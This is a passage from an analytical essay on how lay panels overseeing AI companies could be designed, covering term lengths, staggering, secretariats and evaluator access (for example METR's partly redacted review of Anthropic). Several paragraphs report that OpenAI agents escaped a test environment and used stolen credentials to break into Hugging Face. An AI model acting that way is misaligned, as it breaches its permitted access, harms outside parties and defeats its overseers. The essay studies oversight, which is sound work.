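### Legislators and panel members

If a panel met two days a month, a one-year term would amount to only 24 days of work, which a full-time legislator does in five weeks.

Butcher's interviews with legislators allow a rough estimate of how much short terms increase reliance on insiders. Averaged over eight years in office, a legislator has four years' experience, while a panel member with a one-year term has six months. If 28% of complete newcomers rely heavily on insiders, and reliance falls with experience as fast as Butcher estimated, about 24% of the legislators and just under 28% of the panel members would rely heavily on them. That gap is small for such a large difference in service, but it probably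 understates the effect on a panel, because new legislators arrive with some knowledge of politics and work more days than panel members.

Panel members would mostly avoid the pressures that career ambition puts on legislators. Much of what lobbyists offer politicians is help with re-election, which panel members don't need. The remaining danger is the prospect of a well-paid job after the term ends, which worries Landa and Pevnick. But ambition also makes some politicians better overseers, since exposing a scandal can make their careers, while a panel member who spends months pursuing a missing safety test gains little.

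Low pay helps insiders indirectly. At the Paris assembly's rate of €44 per half-day, a member would earn about €2,100 for 24 days of service. Few people could give up paid work to read safety reports for that amount, so members would rely on whoever wrote the summaries.

Legislatures and AI oversight panels probably differ most in their formal powers. An agency that stonewalls a legislature risks its budget, and even California's inexperienced legislature successfully investigated the state's insurance commissioner. A company that stonewalled an advisory panel would risk only bad publicity. A company also has less reason to capture a panel with weak powers, unless it wants to advertise the panel's approval.

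The panel's narrower task is an advantage. Many newcomers in Michigan didn't realise that monitoring agencies was part of their job, but members of a panel whose only job is monitoring could hardly make that mistake.

Of the findings on legislatures, the one about delay probably applies best to an AI panel, because a member who leaves after a year is easier to wait out than a legislator, who serves longer. The decline in California legislators' changes to the governor's budget applies least, because staff cuts may explain part of it and an AI panel would have no budget to amend.

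### Time served or control of information?

Insiders in all these cases have the advantages of having been there longer and holding the documents. If the documents matter more, longer terms would do little for a panel. One way to find out which advantage matters more is to study experienced specialists who have dealt with AI companies and were under no pressure to leave.

METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, differs sharply from a rotating lay panel. It has evaluated models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies for years. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks between August and October and let it interview employees. METR takes no payment for such work, though the companies give it access to their models.

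METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and that AI probably accounted for most of the gain. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Anthropic says publishing the evidence would help its competitors speed up. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely and say when a finding rested on redacted material. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic describes evaluators as a substitute for publishing information that is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, because outsiders can examine it and report their conclusions.

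Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, then requested the unredacted report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined on 4 December. In a letter to Byrne, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White 2026), White broadly agreed with METR's findings and accepted that the redactions made them hard for others to verify, calling this a trade-off that the company continued to assess. Byrne replied the same day (Byrne 2026). He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that this was no reason to withhold it from a committee that would read it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

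The committee is an established body, British MPs face no term limit, and it knew exactly which document it wanted, so its difficulty had nothing to do with short service. METR's staff, by contrast, had read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report and could disagree with the company. They wrote in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but that Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

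The two versions of that risk report show how much access matters. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. A new panel member with both versions could have seen the difference in tone, while a member with twenty years' experience and only the public version could not have known there was anything to compare.

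Some of the work took skill as well as access, such as deriving the 1.97 figure. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. Laypeople with the same files would have needed someone to explain them.

METR's ability to check Anthropic's claims has varied with the terms of its access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an earlier agreement. They reviewed a different part of the same risk report, relied entirely on the company's internal document, and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it, though it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. A few weeks later, METR had much wider data and could test the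 company's figures against one another.

Permanent bodies can also fail to get access. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. White writes in the letter that Anthropic greatly values its work with the UK's AI Security Institute and wants it to continue. In both accounts, Anthropic decides when to cooperate.

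Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that people control a technology only if they have the information, authority, independence and time to intervene. They observe that evaluators of AI companies can look and warn but can't stop anything. Even full information would therefore leave these evaluators without power. Longer terms would give a panel more time, but not more information, authority or independence.

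### The dismissals at OpenAI

Overseers also get information from employees, and a company has some control over that too. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, which published a detailed report on its investigation in late August. In early October news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cited reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI-safety organisation.

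The two sides disagree about why the researchers were dismissed. OpenAI said that an investigation had found breaches of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and that the company objected to the way it was done but gave no further details. In a joint letter, the researchers said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni believes that all three were dismissed for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

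OpenAI hasn't said publicly what the researchers shared or which rule they broke, so outsiders can't settle the dispute. The answer matters less for a panel because, whether OpenAI enforced the kind of confidentiality rule that most companies have or punished people for helping an evaluator, it decided what its employees could tell outsiders and could dismiss those who went further. The researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement inside the company. If that fear is justified, a panel would hear less from employees whether its members served one year or ten.

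The dismissals also complicate the assumption that insiders stay. Fortune (2024) reported that by August 2024 about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months. *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), the OECD website's machine-written summary of press reports, states that in August 2026 the company dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups. If that is correct, a panel member who began a two-year term in January 2025 would have outlasted the team.

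Career officials in a state agency seldom turn over as fast as AI company staff, so a new member of a panel overseeing an AI company might well be briefed by an equally new employee. The employee could still look up what the company had promised two years earlier, but the panel member could do so only if the panel had kept its own record. Departures may also leave fewer employees willing to tell the panel about a problem, because people who leave over safety are probably among the most willing to do so.

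### New York City's task force

New York City tried something similar with government software. A 2018 city law created a task force on automated decision systems, the programs that agencies use to help decide matters such as school places or policing. Its members included academics, campaigners and city officials. They worked on one report, which they published in November 2019, and lost no power through rotation.

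They still had trouble getting information about the systems they were meant to review. In April 2019 two of the academic members, Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas, told the city council that the task force had not received the information it needed about the city's systems. The law that created the task force did not oblige the city to disclose proprietary information. The final report made general recommendations and contained no inventory of the systems in use.

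The task force was not a lay panel, and some of its members worked for the agencies under review, so insiders had seats on it. The case is useful mainly because lack of expertise and early departures cannot explain why the group remained dependent on what the city chose to show it. Several members knew the subject very well, and nobody had to leave early.

### How the two explanations fit together

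Neither explanation rules out the other. Suppose a panel catches a problem only if the evidence reaches it and a member recognises what the evidence means. If the evidence arrives for a share *a* of problems, and members recognise it for a share *s* of those, the panel catches *a* × *s* of all problems. Suppose also that longer terms would raise *s* from 50% to 90%.

| Share of cases in which evidence reaches the panel | Problems caught with short terms | Problems caught with long terms |
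|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 9% |
| 50% | 25% | 45% |
| 90% | 45% | 81% |

In an example with invented numbers, longer terms add four percentage points when a panel has little access and 36 when it has good access. The pattern fits the lay watchdogs, since Sonoma County's one-year jurors had public records to check, while Oakland's experienced commissioners had to rely on the police's own report.

Length of service may also affect access. A veteran knows which reports exist and can ask for one by name, so a and s may rise together. Rotation could also make a company less willing to share information, because more people would see its secrets. A panel of 100 with two-year terms would give 500 people access over ten years. Anthropic already considers it too risky to show a parliamentary committee the unredacted METR report, and it would have a stronger argument against showing it to a panel chosen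 by lottery.

Control of information comes first, but the best argument that short terms also transfer power in an AI company is that turnover can be presented as a security problem. That gives the company a reason to show a lay panel only redacted documents, leaving the panel to rely on the company's account. The argument is weaker for a small jury that examines one incident under a duty of secrecy like that of California's grand jurors.

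### How fast does knowledge of AI go out of date?

Long service is worth less if what people learn soon goes out of date, as seems to happen in AI. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR then estimated a factor of 2, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3. The forecasts and the estimate may not measure quite the same thing, but the expectations of people who study the question full-time were out of date within a year.

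A simple model shows what this does to the value of experience. Suppose everybody learns at the same steady rate, and half of what a person knows goes out of date every h years. After t years of service, the amount of current knowledge is proportional to

1 − 2^(−t/h).

The table shows how many times as much current knowledge someone with eight years' service would have as a member at the end of a short term.

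| Time for half of knowledge to go out of date | Compared with a member after one year | Compared with a member after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Five years | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| One year | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Six months | 1.3 | 1.1 |

If knowledge lasts, a person with eight years of service has eight times as much of it as a person with one. If half goes out of date every year, the eight-year member has only about twice as much, and a two-year member has about three-quarters as much as the eight-year member. Fast change therefore weakens both the case for long panel terms and the advantage of any insider whose authority rests on years in the job. A civil servant who has advised on AI since 2018 may know less about current models than a juror who has just spent three months studying them.

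Nobody has measured h for AI oversight, and the assumption of equal learning rates is wrong for company staff, who work with new models before the public knows they exist. Someone who learns three times as fast as a panel member has three times as much current knowledge after the same length of service, however quickly that knowledge ages. So rapid change would reduce the power of long-serving officials and experts more than that of the company, whose advantage comes from early access to new models.

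Some knowledge doesn't age in this way. A company's promises still count a year later, and how it behaved after its last embarrassing test helps predict how it will behave after the next one. But technical change can make promises harder to enforce. If a company says it dropped a promised test because newer models have made the test obsolete, a panel needs to know both what the company promised and whether the excuse is sound. Long service helps members know what was promised, but it does little to help them judge the excuse, which takes a specialist with current knowledge.

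### Which tasks need continuity?

How much a panel loses through rotation also depends on its tasks. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* distinguishes between setting values, diagnosing a technical incident, choosing an emergency response, and judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. It recommends assemblies for setting values and for the later judgment, and specialists for the diagnosis.

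The essay argues that assemblies should not do diagnosis because they work slowly, they seldom have the specialised knowledge, and sharing enough detail for a technical diagnosis could itself be dangerous. OpenAI's experience this year supports the point about knowledge. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from the agents in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. If full-time engineers with direct access to the system took about two months, laypeople meeting monthly would have no realistic chance of diagnosing the problem, whether they had served for one year or five.

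Emergencies leave no time for a lay panel to deliberate, so the essay suggests that an assembly set limits on emergency action in advance and that officials act quickly within them. Members could do this in a single term, since they would only be judging which risks are acceptable. They would still depend on experts to tell them which emergencies were likely, and their terms would probably have ended before one happened. Writing the limits in plain words would make them harder for officials to reinterpret once the members had left.

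Newcomers are well suited to judging conduct afterwards, as criminal juries show. Jurors don't need to have witnessed the events, and nobody thinks worse of them for serving only once. After an incident like the one at OpenAI, a panel could ask who noticed the traffic in May, whom they told, and whether the company's response matched its public commitments. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose recording every major decision in writing beforehand, with the evidence, the objections and the name of the person who decided. They would judge the decision by whether the company had disclosed the evidence, admitted the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. A layperson could check most of that from the documents.

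But a panel can't judge conduct until somebody has established what happened, and the account they give affects the panel's judgment. The company, or an evaluator that depends on the company for access, would probably write that account. Opposing advocates, as in Bagg's proposed juries, would help if both had seen the evidence.

The essay leaves out the job of tracking a company's promises from one model to the next. This job takes little technical skill but a lot of continuity, because someone has to notice when a commitment from an earlier year has quietly disappeared. Diagnosis, by contrast, needs specialists however long members serve, and setting values or judging a single incident requires no memory longer than a term. A panel that replaced all its members every year would therefore be weakest at tracking promises.

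## Do staggered terms solve the problem?

When all of a panel's members leave at once, none of their replacements remember what a company promised the old panel. The usual remedy is to stagger terms so that only some members leave at a time, as Ostbelgien's council and many US regulators do. This guarantees that some members always have experience, but it doesn't by itself increase the panel's overall experience.

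### A panel of 24

Suppose a panel has 24 members who serve 18-month terms and need six months to learn the job. If all 24 start together, the panel has no experienced members for the first six months and 24 for the next twelve months, an average of 16 over the term.

Now suppose that eight members leave and eight arrive every six months. At any time, eight are still learning and 16 have finished, so the average number who have finished is again 16. The average is the same because each member still spends two-thirds of a term past the learning period, the share given by 1 − L/T. Staggering only removes the periods when every member is still learning. This helps because a company that knew the schedule could otherwise delay an awkward announcement until one of those periods.

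Staggering can add experience if veterans help newcomers learn faster. If their help cuts the learning period to four months, the panel has 16 experienced members for four months after each intake and 24 for the next two, an average of 18.7.

| Arrangement | Fewest experienced members | Most | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 start together | 0 | 24 | 16.0 |
| Eight start every six months | 16 | 16 | 16.0 |
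| Eight start every six months and veterans help them learn in four | 16 | 24 | 18.7 |

A panel whose members all start together can't gain in this way, because it has no veterans to teach newcomers. Without that help, terms would have to last 27 months to reach the same average. But teaching takes up some of the veterans' time. Each intake of eight people saves two months per person, which adds 16 person-months of experienced service. The 16 veterans serve 64 person-months during the four months of teaching, so the gain would disappear if teaching took up a quarter of their time.

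### Memory that outlasts a term

The averages count experienced members but leave out what they remember. On the staggered panel, someone always has at least a year's first-hand memory, and veterans can pass on older knowledge before they leave. If a company makes a promise on the day a new group joins, those members can tell the group that arrives a year later, which can tell the next. Four retellings would carry the promise through five years. If each one lost a fifth of the detail, about 41% of it would survive, so the panel would still need a written register. But a veteran can add things that a register might leave out, such as that the company gave the same excuse last time.

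Overlapping terms also make it harder for a company to wait out a request. If all 24 members ask for a document in the last month before they leave together, the company can outlast them by delaying for a few weeks. On the staggered panel, at least 16 of the members who asked will still be there for the next six months, and at least eight for a year. The delay needed to outlast most of them averages nine months under either schedule, but with staggered terms it is never less than six.

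### When members leave early

All of this assumes that members serve their full terms. If everyone on the staggered panel left after 12 months instead of 18, and the seats stayed empty until the terms were due to end, the panel would have eight experienced members, eight beginners and eight vacancies. Filling the empty seats for the last six months of each term would add eight beginners but no experienced members, because the replacements would still be learning when they left. Giving each replacement a new 18-month term would raise the average to 12 experienced members, even if the replacements also left after a year, but terms would gradually stop ending on a regular schedule.

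The best evidence on early departures comes from US independent commissions, which regulate subjects such as securities trading and nuclear safety. Several members, including a chair, run each commission, and their terms usually end in different years. *Disappearing Commissioners* (Feinstein and Zaring, 2024) covers 684 former members of eleven commissions, going back to each commission's creation. Associate commissioners, the members other than the chair, served an average of 6.0 years if appointed in the 1980s, 5.1 in the 1990s, 4.8 in the 2000s and 3.9 in the 2010s. Chairs served about five and a half years, whether appointed in 1980–1999 or 2000–2019.

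Feinstein and Zaring argue that staggering preserves expertise only if commissioners serve out their terms and vacancies don't last. On a five-member commission with five-year terms, one member should always be in the final year and know the agency well. If commissioners leave after two or three years, the commission may have no such member, even though the law still staggers the terms.

The real decline in tenure is probably smaller than the measured one. Feinstein and Zaring left out commissioners who were still serving when they collected the data in early 2022, so someone appointed in 2018 counts only if that person had already left. This lowers the average for the 2010s but should have little effect on the fall from 6.0 years in the 1980s to 4.8 in the 2000s. Most of the commissions have five-year terms, so an average of six years must include some second terms, and part of the decline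 may come from fewer reappointments rather than early resignations. The year of appointment also explains only about 2% of the variation in how long associates served.

Some early departures are strategic. Feinstein and Zaring cite research finding that, after a new president took office, commissioners from the president's party left an average of eleven months before their terms ended. Those from the other party left only four and a half months early, apparently to delay the president's chance to replace them. Members of a panel chosen by lot would have no such reason to time their departure, since nobody could pick their successors, but they would have ordinary reasons to leave, such as a new job or a sick parent. Niemi and Rulison report that legislators in some states with term limits also leave before they reach the limit, so a schedule can cause more turnover than it requires.

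Feinstein and Zaring suggest keeping commissioners in office by raising their pay with service and taking the increase away from anyone who resigns early. A lay panel could similarly pay members a bonus for completing a full term, although this wouldn't help a member who can't afford to miss work now. Organisers can also line up substitutes. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) treats choosing them as an optimisation problem. Substitutes who don't attend from the start begin learning only when they take the seat.

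### Members who can be dismissed

Staggered terms also give little protection if someone can remove members at will. Members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, serve staggered seven-year terms. A 1914 law allowed the president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two remaining Democratic commissioners because their service did not fit his administration's priorities, without alleging any of these grounds. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled that the restriction was unconstitutional and that a president may remove such officials at will.

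The ruling concerns officials who exercise executive power, and the Court declined to define the limits of that power. An advisory panel might therefore fall outside the ruling, but a federal panel that could give companies binding orders would probably be covered. On the same day, the Court found that the administration had wrongly denied a Federal Reserve official the chance to argue her case before dismissing her (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). A panel's founding rules could require such a hearing before anyone removed a member. Without such a rule, a government could quickly undo the staggering by dismissing members.

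### Veterans as insiders

Even when staggering works as intended, it leaves some panel members more experienced than others. In the example, the eight newest members join 16 colleagues who know the company, the records and the panel's habits. These veterans also have two-thirds of the votes. If newcomers ask them what matters, the veterans can shape the agenda much as company staff or officials could.

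Feinstein and Zaring expect something similar on commissions as the gap in experience between chairs and associates widens. Chairs decide which proposals come to a vote, divide the budget, and hire and promote staff. One chair of the Federal Communications Commission barred career employees from speaking to the other commissioners without permission. But most of these powers date from reorganisations in the 1950s and 1960s, long before the recent fall in associates' length of service. Feinstein and Zaring suspect that weak associates leave sooner and that shorter service also weakens associates. They cite the 2002 survey of state legislators by Carey and colleagues for the second claim, so the commissions don't provide independent evidence for it.

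Veterans on a lay panel would be much weaker insiders than a federal chair. They would be at most 12 months ahead of the newcomers and leave within a year. They would become more powerful if the panel let them choose the chair from among themselves, write the agenda and represent the panel to the company. A panel could avoid this by choosing its chair by lot and changing chairs often, as the Athenians did.

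A panel could also let a minority of members add items to the agenda. Feinstein and Zaring suggest this for commissions, on the model of the Supreme Court, where four of the nine justices can agree to hear a case. The same proportion of a 24-member panel would be 11 people, which is more than one intake. With a threshold of eight, the newest members could raise a question even if every veteran thought it was settled.

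Openness rules may make it harder for veterans to teach newcomers. A 1976 US law requires commissions to hold many of their meetings in public. It covers discussions among several commissioners but not a conversation between one commissioner and an employee, so Feinstein and Zaring argue that it encourages chairs to consult staff instead of colleagues. A similar rule for a panel could unintentionally discourage veterans from briefing newcomers informally and lead newcomers to consult staff instead. Exempting training sessions in which the panel makes no decisions would avoid this.

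### Choosing successive panels by lottery

Small intakes also make it harder for a panel to reflect the population. An intake of eight can give one seat each to groups that make up an eighth of the population, but it doesn't have enough seats for smaller groups. Organisers could give small groups turns in successive intakes, if they can keep track of whose turn it is. Kalaycı and Micha worked out how a lottery could do this while giving everyone the same chance of selection.

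One proposal sets three requirements for a series of panels. Any group of similar people large enough to deserve a seat on a single panel should get one on every panel. Smaller groups should get seats once enough panels have sat. Everyone should have an equal chance of serving on one of the panels. With panels of eight, a group needs 12.5% of the population to deserve a seat on every panel, but only 4.2% to deserve one seat across the first three panels and 2.1% across the first six.

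Ordinary quotas struggle to represent every group because people belong to many groups at once. Six characteristics with three possible values each produce 729 combinations, far more than a panel has seats. Kalaycı and Micha instead assume that organisers can assign a distance to every pair of people, which is small if the two are alike in relevant ways, such as age, region and occupation. A group is represented if someone on the panel is close enough to one of its members.

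Their simplest method works for panels of equal size. For six panels of eight, it has three steps:

1. Draw all 48 people at the start, using a lottery that gives everyone an equal chance and spreads the places across groups of similar people.
2. Sort the 48 into eight clusters of six people who resemble each other.
3. Send one person from each cluster to each panel, at random.

Every panel then has someone from each cluster, and the 48 people together represent smaller groups that no single panel could. The mathematical guarantee is loose, however. If a group's width is the distance between its two most different members, at least one member is guaranteed a representative within six widths among the 48 people, but only within 26 widths on a single panel. If age were the only characteristic, a group whose ages spanned three years might have a representative on a single panel who was 78 years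 older or younger than the group's nearest member. These are worst-case limits, and real panels would usually do much better.

The simplest method also doesn't guarantee representation across the early panels taken together, so a small group might wait until the sixth panel for its seat. Kalaycı and Micha offer two ways to fix this. One builds groups for the whole series first, then nests them inside the larger groups that deserve seats earlier. Its guarantee covers every panel and every stage of the series, but can become about four times looser with each extra panel. Over ten panels, it can become about a million times looser, which makes it useless.

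The other method gives up the guarantee for individual panels in order to keep a fixed limit at every stage:

1. For each stage, grow a circle around every person at the same speed. When a circle contains enough people who are not yet in a group, they become a group that deserves a seat by that stage.
2. Link each group to a nearby group from a later stage that is no more spread out, and continue until the last stage.
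3. Draw one person at random from each group in the last stage, and fill any remaining places by lottery.
4. Give the earliest seats to the people whose chains of linked groups began earliest.

One person can then represent a whole chain of groups. Kalaycı and Micha do not settle whether any method could keep a fixed limit both for each panel and for every stage.

None of these methods was designed for staggered terms, because each assumes that successive panels share no members. Organisers could treat each intake of eight as a separate panel, but the 24 sitting members would then be the three latest intakes. The guarantees apply to each intake and to all intakes since the beginning, but not specifically to the latest three. A group that makes up a twenty-fourth of the population, and so deserves one of the 24 seats, could therefore go without one for some time.

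Drawing everyone at the start creates practical problems too. With an intake every six months, the last of six groups would wait two and a half years to begin, and some of its members would move away or lose interest. A company that obtained the list would have years to get to know the people on it.

Giving small groups turns in a shared seat also reduces institutional memory. If two groups share a seat, a company's promise to the first group may come due while the second holds the seat. The new member could read about the promise but would have less personal reason to pursue it.

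### Longer terms, holdovers and handovers

A panel could also retain more experience by lengthening terms, keeping a few members on, or overlapping old and new members. The table shows these changes applied to the same 24-member panel, assuming that learning takes six months and that veterans don't speed it up.

| Arrangement | Fewest experienced members | Average | Longest anyone serves |
|---|---|---|---|
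| 36-month terms, with a third leaving each year | 16 | 20.0 | 36 months |
| 18-month terms ending together, with eight members staying for a second term | 8 | 18.7 | 36 months |
| 18-month terms ending together, after a two-month handover | 0 | 18.7 | 20 months |
| 18-month staggered terms, after a two-month handover | 16 | 18.7 | 20 months |

Longer single terms work best, but only if people complete them. Members of the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors may serve 14 years, the longest term in the US regulatory system, yet they have served 6.6 years on average and half have left within about five. People drawn by lot, who have other jobs and no professional stake in the post, might be even less likely to stay. Fewer might also accept an invitation to serve three years, which would leave the panel less representative.

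Longer terms may help most with slow work. Feinstein and Zaring expect commissioners who plan to leave soon to avoid writing new rules, which they may not be there to finish, and to prefer enforcement cases that bring quick wins. A rule takes nearly a year from formal proposal to completion at the Securities and Exchange Commission and nearly two years at the Federal Communications Commission. A panel member with an 18-month term has 12 months left after learning the job, so everyone who started a two-year investigation would leave before it ended. Staggering helps here if the panel gives long investigations to its newest trained members.

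Some oversight jobs don't require long service. Japan has committees of 11 citizens, drawn by lottery from the electoral register, who review prosecutors' decisions not to bring charges. The *White Paper on Crime 2012* from Japan's Ministry of Justice reports that there were 165 of these committees and that their members served for six months. Such a short term can be enough because in each case the members decide whether one decision was right, much like the narrow questions that Bagg would give to oversight juries. If the job took six months to learn, members would leave just as they became competent.

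Holdover members, such as the Californian grand jurors who stay for a second year, raise the average as much as a two-month handover does, but they also concentrate experience in a few people. For the first six months of each term, the eight holdovers in the example would be the only members who knew the job, so whoever chose them would have great influence over the panel. Drawing them by lot from members willing to continue would remove that influence, but not the gap in experience.

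A handover spreads experience more evenly, because new members learn by watching the outgoing ones before they can vote. It costs more, since the panel pays two groups for two months in every 18, which adds about 11% more days of service. A full six-month handover would give the panel 24 experienced voting members at all times, but would cost a third more. Newcomers might also absorb their predecessors' opinions of the company along with their knowledge, which would weaken the fresh perspective that rotation is meant to provide.

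### Former members and training

Former members can remember promises from before anyone on the current panel joined. An alumni group could check the panel's list of outstanding promises once a year, or take questions from newcomers. Members of the French climate convention formed an association, and former grand jurors train most new grand jurors in California, but there appears to be little evidence on how much such groups help their successors catch broken promises. Alumni would also lose access to confidential documents, so anything they told newcomers about those documents would come from memory, with nothing to check it against.

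Some former panel members might go to work for the company they oversaw. Feinstein and Zaring propose that the existing two-year ban on lobbying a former agency should run from the scheduled end of a commissioner's term, even if the commissioner resigned early. A panel could apply the same rule to jobs with the company, which would remove one reason to leave early.

A panel could also draw on former members' knowledge by letting them return after a gap, as some US states do with legislators. Niemi and Rulison count more than 20 cases between 1994 and 2004 in which senators who had reached their limit came back through the lower house. A panel could put former members back in the lottery after a few years, but few would be drawn for a national panel. Reserving one or two seats for them would work better, but it would give them a second turn that most citizens never get, which conflicts with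 the equal chance that Kalaycı and Micha require.

Training has been tried more widely than the other remedies. Legislatures with term limits expanded their courses for new members and began choosing future leaders early, to prepare them for posts they would hold within a few years. Niemi and Rulison conclude that these changes "somewhat mitigated" the damage, but that good programmes take great effort and may still not make up for lost time. New legislators also had less chance to learn by watching, because members with short careers wanted to draft and debate bills straight away.

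A lay panel could protect that time by giving newcomers no formal duties for their first few weeks. Much of a legislator's training concerns parliamentary procedure, which an AI panel could keep simple. Newcomers would find it harder to learn how a particular company tests its models and what it has already promised. A course could teach the testing methods in advance, but the company's record changes with every release, so someone would have to update that material between intakes.

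## Does an independent secretariat protect a panel or become the new insider?

When a panel's members change often, someone has to update the training material and the list of outstanding promises between intakes, and most of that work would fall to a secretariat. Its permanent staff could preserve the knowledge that departing members take with them, but they could also gain the influence over new members that a company's staff would otherwise have.

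### What the staff would do

The secretariat's simplest task is keeping records. If a company promises to repeat a failed test before its next release, a useful register entry would give the exact words, the date, the person who made the promise, the deadline, and the evidence needed to show that the company had kept it. Staff would check the entry at the deadline, whether or not any panel member remembered it. They would have little discretion, because anyone could compare the entry with the minutes. Newcomers would probably use such a register. *Epilogue* (Kousser, 2010) reports, from 2001 interviews in eleven legislatures with term limits, that the newer members asked for and used computerised information.

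Other tasks leave staff more room for choice. They decide which caveats to leave out when they put a technical report into plain language, and which old disputes still matter when they brief newcomers. They might also arrange tests that the company has not run. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) suggests that a company's ethics board could commission an outside audit or a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. But it warns that reviewing how a company manages risk takes expertise that most board members lack and more time than part-time members have. A lay panel would know even less, so its staff would probably choose the testers, write their instructions and explain the results.

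### What Maine built

In 1996 Maine became the first state where term limits forced out members of both chambers. *Term Limits, the Standing Committees, and Institutional Response* (Moen and Palmer, 2002) reports that House committee heads had served on their committees for an average of eight years in the early 1990s but less than four by 1999–2000. Committees received 1,550 bills in 1995 and 2,224 in 1999, partly because newcomers proposed ideas without knowing that earlier legislatures had already considered them. The committees postponed 14% of the 1999 bills to the next session. Leaders then made clearing this backlog a priority, and the legislature's policy staff sent them regular, detailed reports on where bills stood. In 2001 the committees postponed only 7%, but the staff's tracking explains only part of the drop because fewer bills arrived that year.

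Maine's legislature also authorised an office to investigate state agencies, the Office of Program Evaluation and Government Accountability (OPEGA), partly because of term limits. There were other reasons too. An editorial in the Bangor Daily News had complained that legislators were making life-and-death decisions without neutral expert advice, and 44 states, most of them without term limits, already had such an office.

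Maine's Government Oversight Committee, which has 12 legislators split evenly between the parties and the two chambers, chooses what OPEGA investigates. OPEGA (2026) reports nine permanent posts and five projects completed in 2025. At that rate, an AI secretariat could investigate each of five companies once a year. OPEGA's review of conflicts of interest in the state's cannabis office took about seven months. Its review of the finances of Maine's veterans' homes was requested in 2023 and ended in March 2025, after a legislative election. If a panel with one-year terms had ordered that second review, its permanent staff would have had to finish it for the members' successors.

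The Levin Center's *State Legislative Oversight* (2021) is the fullest outside assessment, and it relies on documents and interviews with three people in 2018. It found that most legislators had no time for oversight and only OPEGA's committee conducted it consistently. But OPEGA was too small for full-scale audits and had produced fewer than five reports a year.

One of those reports followed the deaths of two girls in separate cases of abuse that the state's health department had known about. The governor proposed hiring more caseworkers and raising their pay. OPEGA's nine-page briefing identified different problems. In one case, a caseworker had not followed procedures and lacked proper supervision. In the other, staff had shared information but perhaps not reassessed it often enough. The briefing gave legislators an account of the deaths that did not come from the governor. When the governor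 resisted letting the head of the department testify, the committee issued a subpoena.

Maine's budget committee offers a rough comparison. It had a nonpartisan office of 11 people, about the same size as OPEGA, and its members faced the same term limits. It used to hold hearings on wasteful spending between sessions, but by 2018 it had held none for nearly three years, and observers blamed frequent turnover among its members. Its staff office still had "program review" in its name but no longer reviewed programmes. A permanent duty to investigate may therefore matter as much as permanent staff, although two committees are too few to prove it.

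The evidence that OPEGA improved the state's work is weaker. In 2008 the Sun Journal quoted a senator's tally that OPEGA had found $167,000 in misused money and recommended more than $2 million in savings. The senator sat on the oversight committee and was defending the office against abolition, and the state may not have achieved the recommended savings.

### Oklahoma and North Dakota

Oklahoma created its Legislative Office of Fiscal Transparency (LOFT) in 2019. Greg Treat, the senator who wrote the law, said that lawmakers had depended wholly on agencies for details of their budgets and programmes, according to LOFT's *Not here to seek glory*. Mike Osburn, a member of the committee that oversees the office, told the Tulsa Beacon that it had "really closed a learning gap" for legislators with so little time to learn. Both men had reason to praise the office, and there appears to be no independent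 measure of its effect.

Butcher interviewed legislators in Oklahoma and three other states in 2019, the year the law passed. Researchers could still repeat the interviews to see whether legislators' reliance on agency workers has fallen more in Oklahoma than in the other states.

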